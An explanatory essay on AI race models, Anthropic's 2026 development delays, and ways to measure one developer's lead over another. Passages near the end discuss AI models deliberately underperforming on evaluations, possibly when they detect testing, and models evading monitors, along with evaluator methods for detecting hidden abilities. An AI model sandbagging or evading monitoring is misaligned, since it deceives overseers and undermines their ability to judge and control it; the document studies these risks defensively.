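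An example with invented numbers shows when a lead is long enough for safety to catch up. Measure capability in months of work at full speed, and suppose safety work raises the threshold for dangerous capability half as fast as a racing company advances. If the leader stops 4 months above the threshold, safety needs 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months to catch up. A follower that starts 10 months behind is still 2 months behind when the danger ends. A follower that starts 5 months behind catches up with the leader while the leader's system is still 1.5 months above the threshold. If the follower then joins the pause, both wait another 3 months. If it keeps racing, it pushes the frontier up again, and the leader has only postponed the danger.

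So a leader can wait out the danger alone only if

G ≥ D/g

where G is its lead and D its distance above the threshold. The lead in this formula is the forward-looking gap.

The length of the pause depends on how fast safety research goes. If it goes at half of racing speed, a system 4 months above the threshold needs a pause of 8 months. At a tenth of racing speed, it needs 40 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and anyone who agrees has a reason to want a lead of years. Someone more hopeful about safety research could settle for a lead of months.

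Both companies have the same top speed, so a leader that keeps racing can't lengthen its lead and only gets further above the threshold. If safety advances at half of racing speed, each extra month of racing adds a month to the pause the leader will need. If safety advances at a tenth of racing speed, each extra month adds nine. The imaginary company Magma, which races until quite late and then slows down, could follow the model's recommendation as long as its systems stayed below the threshold. If it found out a few months late that they had passed it, it would need a much longer pause.

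The leader does not always pause. A pause is most needed when the frontier is too far above the threshold, but the leader then races forever, because a long wait would reduce its growth and still leave it exposed to the danger.

A careful leader also eventually gives up its whole lead. In the example with a 10-month lead, the leader has 2 months left when safety catches up. It then moves at half speed while the follower races, and the follower draws level four months later. The leader therefore stays ahead for a year after it first pauses, and any transfer of control that relies on its caution would have to happen within that year.

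### What the leader expects its rival to do

Whether companies follow this pattern depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, changing rate does. They compare it with two cutoffs written in terms of α, the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, and β, the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability rises.

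| Effective hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race. Companies that start level at the threshold can't keep up a shared slow pace |
| Between the cutoffs | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | The pacing profile holds, and racing regardless of danger doesn't |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two evenly matched companies give up when both slow down to the pace of safety progress. If they lose less than that to the danger, even a joint slowdown isn't worth it. The upper cutoff is the profit growth from its own capability that a company gives up when it slows down alone. Above it, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never stops racing.

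Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A company at the threshold has a small lead. If it expects the follower to slow down after drawing level, the leader slows down too, and neither company is ever in danger. If it expects the follower to race on regardless, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races, even though the difference is only about 1.5%. The lead and the danger are the same in both cases, so a lead of that size doesn't by itself make a company careful.

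Both companies in the example would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. An agreement between them could last, because each knows that breaking it would start a race. In Gan's case, each laboratory gained by breaking a voluntary agreement even if the others kept it.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at four fifths of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Greater danger and more patience also help. But in the version of the model where danger rises steadily with distance, a race would still be possible even if safety research moved almost as fast as the companies.

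In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a leader can't use its time to speed up safety research, which is what a careful leader most hopes to do. If it could do so by moving people and chips to that research, its pause could be shorter and it would have more reason to take one. The companies in the model also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace.

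### Progress that rivals can't see

All of this assumes that each company can see how capable the other's systems are, but companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, before a rival sees a new system. A company that secretly breaks an agreement to go slowly then builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond, where g is the agreed pace as a fraction of racing speed. If g is one half, a delay of six weeks, like the one before outside partners got Claude Mythos Preview, could hide a lead of three weeks' full-speed work.

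The length of the delay matters only when racing is moderately dangerous, in which case companies can sustain pacing if the delay is short enough. If racing is only mildly dangerous, they can't sustain it whatever the delay, and if racing is very dangerous, they can sustain it despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could help by shortening the delay. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this is possible even with a secretive company, since METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. An evaluator might similarly confirm that a company had slowed down without revealing how its models work.

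Information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In the earlier one, it raises risk because teams learn who is ahead before making a choice they can't take back, and a close race makes them reckless. In the later one, it lowers risk because companies can see what their rivals are doing and respond. If both models are roughly right, knowing whether a rival has paused would be more useful than knowing exactly how far ahead it is.

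*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each stop developing stronger AI only once, and permanently. In the model, the danger comes from developing stronger AI and disappears when both companies stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than the point at which either would stop if it mistakenly believed that its rival had just frozen its own technology.

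A developer with no rival therefore stops no later than two competitors do, which gives some support to the idea that a very long lead makes a developer more cautious. But being ahead makes no difference when a further advance raises a company's profit by the same percentage no matter how advanced its rival is. In that case, a monopolist goes exactly as far as two companies that can watch each other perfectly.

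If companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Quick detection prevents this, though each company would still prefer the other to stop first. When each company strongly suspects that the other is the kind that never stops, they race until disaster even if both are in fact rational. When trust is moderate, better detection can at first make things worse, because a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

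Fudenberg and Koh begin that paper with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, both were willing to stop if the others did, which is the position the model describes.

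### How 338 people played

Real people don't always behave like players in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online each played a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

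Choosing Unsafe made a player who won or tied more likely to suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Participants still often chose Unsafe.

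Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. They then looked for other patterns in the data, which are weaker evidence than a successful prediction because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look meaningful by chance.

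Copying the opponent was the most reliable pattern. When a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%. This held whether or not the analysis controlled for how the player had begun the game.

Being ahead had a less certain effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this strong about 5% of the time. That analysis included each player's first-round choice. Without it, each step lowered the odds by only about a fifth and the p-value rose to 0.113, which most researchers would not count as a finding.

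The effect also depended on the leader's previous move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates lean slightly the other way, toward more unsafe play with a bigger lead, so being ahead apparently didn't make these players more careful.

The rules of the game complicate comparisons with AI companies. Players started level and could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so every leader had taken more risks than their rival. A real company might lead because it has more chips or better researchers. The rules also gave leaders a special reason for caution. Players who finished behind faced no setback, so the risk mattered most to those who expected to win. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, including people outside the race.

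Fernández Domingos and Han emphasize that people who fell behind tended to take more risks. If companies behave similarly, a long lead would make the leader somewhat more careful and its followers less so. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, only the most advanced system is dangerous, so a reckless follower does no harm while it stays behind. In reality, a follower could cause a disaster with a system as advanced as one the leader had built safely two years earlier. The leader's caution would protect everyone only if the leader had also shared a remedy that the follower was willing to use.

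### What Anthropic did while it was ahead

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case in 2026 of a leading developer holding back a model. It marked a sudden jump in Anthropic's capabilities, as described in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. On June 9, nine weeks later, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

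Anthropic gave up nine weeks of ordinary sales of its best model. That would have been harder if a competitor had been selling an equally good one, so the episode fits the idea that a lead makes it easier to wait. But Anthropic restricted only who could use the model. Its employees had access throughout and could use it to build the next one. Keeping the model from the public also kept rivals from distilling it, so in this case caution may have helped the company stay ahead.

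In November the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was speeding up its AI development while its chief executive urged everyone to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) relied on an assessment by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

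Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That estimate is quite uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

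Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12, about eleven months into the faster period and less than seven weeks before METR's staff finished, so the figures can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterward. They suggest that it sped up considerably in the year before, including the months after Amodei said in January that he would prefer a pause by everyone. It is hard to see much restraint in this, though it isn't exactly hypocrisy, since he had not promised to slow down alone.

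METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn. A company can speed up this way without deciding to hurry, simply by letting its staff use each new model. To work at last year's pace, it would have to withhold tools it already has from them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so the decision to withhold them would probably get harder.

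A leader also has to recognize when it has gone too far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, but a leader that overestimates it will start its pause late and then need a longer one.

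The clearest sign of restraint came on November 30, when Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic had taken "voluntary and unilateral actions" in line with the law he was proposing. Most importantly, it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety work.

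News reports differed on what Anthropic was delaying. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause on the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan (2026) had a similar headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the passage that Rojas quotes is about pretraining. The distinction matters because a company that delays only a release can keep making its private models stronger, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation, though Anthropic can still improve and use the models it has.

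Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At twice its earlier speed, Anthropic would give up about as much progress in those six weeks as it used to make in twelve. Whether that is enough depends on how far its models are above the safety threshold, which nobody can measure. If safety research advanced at half the racing speed, a six-week delay would make up for a system that was three weeks of racing progress above the threshold.

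Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A share price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would make the company lose its position, as one would expect if its lead was comfortably longer than six weeks. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of character than one that required a greater sacrifice.

Anthropic may have slowed down for reasons other than being ahead. It faced growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies, and Amodei wanted to show that he believed in the law he was asking for. OpenAI had also paused some of its work by September. It was apparently behind at the time, since its best public model scored below Anthropic's the following month, so position in the race can't explain both decisions.

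Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He thinks outsiders can't always tell when it had a choice. He also doubts that it needs to be ahead to set an example.

Anthropic will face a harder test in January than it did in November. Amodei promised a delay of at least six weeks. If the work on security and alignment is unfinished by January, and OpenAI or Google has nearly caught up, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay with a much smaller lead.

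## How a lead could be measured

Anthropic can't judge in January whether it has time for a longer delay unless it knows how close OpenAI and Google are. A government deciding when to step in would need to know the same about every developer. Published estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed American ones in the spring and summer of 2026 ranged from about five weeks to eight months. Most of that spread comes from differences in which tests people chose and how they converted scores into time.

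### From test scores to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. No single benchmark can track the most advanced models for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones score close to 100%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge every model by the same benchmark, since each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

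Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but quite different slopes.

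| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 150 looks 20 percentage points better than a model at 140 on WeirdML, and 47 points better on ARC-AGI. The size of a percentage-point gap on one benchmark therefore depends partly on how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with capability.

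The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so a program estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. If a dozen models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores on both show how hard the new one is relative to the old. A later model that took only the new test can then be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about capability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

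Each score also comes with a range, which can be wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a 90% chance that its true score lay between 148.4 and 159.3.

### From points to months

The simplest way to convert a gap in points into time is to divide it by the yearly rise in the best score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, or about seven months at that rate.

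The same gap in points represents a longer lead when scores are rising more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose only about half as fast before April 2024, so the same 8 points would then have represented more than a year of progress.

The other way is to match dates. Researchers take the follower's best model and find the last date when the frontier was no better. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models comes from doing this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors the follower, and the lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's.

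A third way to measure the gap is by the time between one developer's releases. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap on the same index can therefore be correctly measured as four, six, seven or eight and a half months.

Matching dates has the advantage of depending only on which of two models is better, and an index can rank models correctly even if the distances between their scores are misleading. Dividing by a speed assumes that every point represents the same amount of ability, and nobody has shown that the step from 140 to 150 is as big as the step from 130 to 140.

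Date matching gives jumpy results because models arrive every few weeks or months. The follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model, then drops at once. No Chinese model beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, when the lag had reached 14 months. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This gives a steadier answer, but it would hide a sudden breakthrough by either side until several more models confirmed it.

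### What researchers measured

Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models covers 2023 to about the end of 2025, when the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. For that average, Epoch AI counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The four-month figure for open-weight models covers the first five months of 2026 and was calculated under different rules. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that China closed almost half the gap, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap grew slightly.

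The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form that gives each task its own difficulty but not its own slope. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

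On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
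| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, non-public questions) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, non-public questions) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

The most informative comparison is between the two software tests. DeepSeek was 7 percentage points behind on the public test and 34 behind on the private one. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that open-weight developers probably tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. But tuning isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking test, which draws on challenges from a public website. Both models also score so near the top of the mathematics and science tests that those tests could hardly show a large difference.

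Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. This widely quoted figure is also a difference in score, which can't be converted into time unless we know how fast such scores rise. DeepSeek was only three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test, but CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

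For a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, America's AI lead over China seemed to have vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* soon argued that a lead of 6 to 12 months might have disappeared. The evidence came mainly from Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

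Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks measured vision or agentic work. None covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and the few that involved mathematics were not very demanding.

scaling01 then estimated the gap with two different indices. The first, from the company Artificial Analysis, takes 58% of its weight from work as an agent and short coding tasks, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. The second was Epoch AI's index, on which Kimi K3 scored a provisional 155.5. The backward-looking gap was more than three times as long on Epoch AI's index, for the same model in the same week.

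| Measurement | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
| DeepSeek's chosen tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 (2.9 by trend lines) |
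| scaling01, Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 (6.1 by trend lines) |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI looked at hacking, which Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In one test, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for those models.

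In another test, models tried to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

These results are preliminary, and the institutes could run only a few tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. With those safeguards on, the American models would give the public less help than these scores suggest, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The models therefore differed less in how much they would help an ordinary attacker than in what they could do.

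The claim that the lead had gone and the finding that Kimi K3 was far behind were both fair readings of the tests behind them. Kimi K3 was excellent at making web pages but mediocre at breaking into computers. A business choosing a supplier would care more about web pages, but hacking and AI research matter more for judging how long a leader could safely pause. Readers could learn little about those two abilities from the headline.

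### Leads in particular skills

Epoch AI's June review of Claude Mythos Preview estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, meaning that it reached its score about seven months before past progress would have predicted. The practical gain in finding those flaws was unclear. A rival exactly on trend would therefore have been about seven months behind at exploiting flaws, and perhaps much closer at finding them.

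Advantages like this can be brief. By July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that several publicly released models had completed the simulated network attack, and that the ability was no longer limited to a few models.

A single index that averages across skills works well if a model that is better at one thing is usually better at everything, which has been roughly true so far. When developers specialize, the index is less reliable, and the average can be wrong for every purpose. For example, if a follower fell two years behind overall but stayed level at AI research, it might catch up quickly, and the index would not show this risk.

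### Leads in task length

A lead stated in months also doesn't show how much more capable the leader's models are. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a more concrete idea. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers calculate it by recording how long human experts take to complete each task, then estimating how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

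Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If two developers are on this path, L months apart, the leader's models can do tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as the follower's can. The table assumes the leader's models have a horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR found for a public model.

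| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5 hours 48 minutes |
| 2 years | About 100 | 16 minutes |
| 3 years | About 1,000 | A minute and a half |

With an eight-month lead, the leader can give its AI a few days' work, while the follower can give its AI most of a day's work. With a two-year lead, the leader's AI handles projects while the follower's handles small chores.

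The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Even a 10% error matters over a long period, though, because it would put the ratio for a two-year lead anywhere from about 67 to 170.

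The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them all too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Much of that error would cancel out when comparing two developers, because it affects both. ErnestScribbler also mentions that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. This bias could change the doubling time too, and outsiders can't check for it.

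A bigger difficulty is that the tests have too few tasks hard enough for the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval represents 13 months of progress, which is longer than the lead anyone was trying to measure. METR has since added much longer tasks. But the models of a developer two years ahead would presumably be too capable for those as well, and evaluators would have to write tests for a kind of system that nobody outside the company had used.

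Some abilities are hard to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A test that every model fails can't show which developer is ahead. Yet an ability that is hard to test, such as judging what to research next, may be what turns a modest lead into a long one.

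Benchmarks also exaggerate the length of the tasks that models can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the exaggeration is the same for every developer, the ratios in the table still hold. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. In that case, the horizon in real work takes longer to double, and a two-year lead would correspond to a factor much smaller than 100.

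### Models that outsiders can't test

All the lags measured so far compare released models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. Followers may hold models back too, so the correction has two parts:

true gap = measured gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a Chinese developer seems, from release dates, to be five months behind the American leader. If the Chinese developer releases its models two weeks after finishing them and the American leader takes 15 weeks, the true gap is about eight months. scaling01 suspects that release dates understate the American lead in this way, partly because American developers do more safety testing before release, which might add a month.

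Correcting for unreleased models could increase or reduce the apparent lead of one American company over another. Suppose one appears to be two months ahead, and each might be holding models back for up to 15 weeks. The apparent leader could be anywhere from 24 weeks ahead to six weeks behind. Outsiders therefore find it very hard to tell which American company is in front, let alone by how much, and the companies can't easily tell either.

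A long lead should in one respect be easier to detect than a short one, because a delay of 15 weeks would matter much less if the true lead was two years. But a company could stop releasing its best models, and outsiders would see only good, unremarkable products from it. Its spending on chips would be one clue, since it would be far higher than its sales could explain. But governments have missed larger projects, as the Americans did when they misjudged Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb.

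### What a trustworthy measurement would need

An independent evaluator would have to test the unreleased models. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come, and the terms of its access are a useful precedent. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

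To measure a lead, the evaluators would need the same access to both the leading company and its nearest rival, and would need to run the same tests on both at about the same time. If the nearest rival is Chinese, an American evaluator can test its open-weight models after they are released, but probably not before.

The tests would have to be private, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek show, but they are harder to keep private when the model is closed. DeepSeek V4's weights were public, so CAISI could run it on rented chips without DeepSeek seeing the questions. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so every question passes through them. An evaluator working inside the company could insist on deleting the records afterward. Otherwise each test might be usable for only one round.

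Some people prefer a measure taken from training to one based on tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit.

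*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. At a rate of 14 points a year, loss would have missed more than eight months of progress across that 10-point gain. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index and OpenAI's o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower, and therefore better, loss (0.876 against 0.902).

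Developers could change their loss figures by altering what they train on or how they format the test. A limit on loss might also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Loss is also hard to use as a measure of who is ahead because each company calculates it with its own code. Only the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, not the figures themselves. The slopes may still be useful, since a forward-looking gap depends on how fast each developer is moving, and outsiders know very little about that.

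Anthropic proposes to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Combining the measures would be clearly better than relying on any one of them. Including the ability to evade monitoring is particularly useful, because a developer whose AI can escape its monitors has less time to work safely than its lead suggests. But the companies would produce the figures themselves, and a government would learn nothing from their exchange unless they let it see the data.

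Each developer's computing power would help show how fast it is likely to move next. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, and warns that the shares would change if developers agreed to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check such figures. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the purpose, and publish the share of computing power that went to capability research. In their illustration, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it.

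Dean and Larsen don't think simple logs would be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise capability research as something else. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Audits that accurate could detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but perhaps not a small secret project.

Total computing power is a less reliable guide to how capable a single model is. In early December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad for agreements like Plan A, which depend on inspectors watching every cluster big enough to matter. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, a smaller cluster that is easier to hide could produce one. Another forum member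 replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, and that the strongest probably used more. Either way, an evaluator would have to look at both the chips and the models.

Deliberate underperformance could make even good private tests unreliable. A leader might want its models to look weaker than they are, to avoid government attention or escape a duty to delay. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, applies only if there is clear evidence that it is well ahead. A follower might do the same to avoid tighter export controls. A model might also underperform without being instructed to if it detected that it was being tested.

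Evaluators have some ways to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. They can use item response theory to predict which tasks a model of a given capability should solve, then look more closely at a model that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers, since an ability that appears after very little training was probably there already. And if a company's staff rely on a model every day for work it supposedly can't do, evaluators should be able to see that in the usage records. None of these methods is certain to work, especially if the model is better at hiding its abilities than the evaluators are at finding them.

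Models can also underperform by accident. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own published results. scaling01 notes that most benchmarks don't try to get the best possible performance out of a model, because that takes too much time and money. A fair comparison would give both developers' models the same generous budget.

To know how long its lead will last, a leader planning a pause has to forecast the follower's speed, because even perfect measurements of both developers would describe only the present. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, and extended the trend for Chinese models to that score. On that projection they would reach it on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly eight months after the launch of Kimi K3. Using Moonshot's own trend instead gives December 23, 2026, so that forecast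 can soon be checked.

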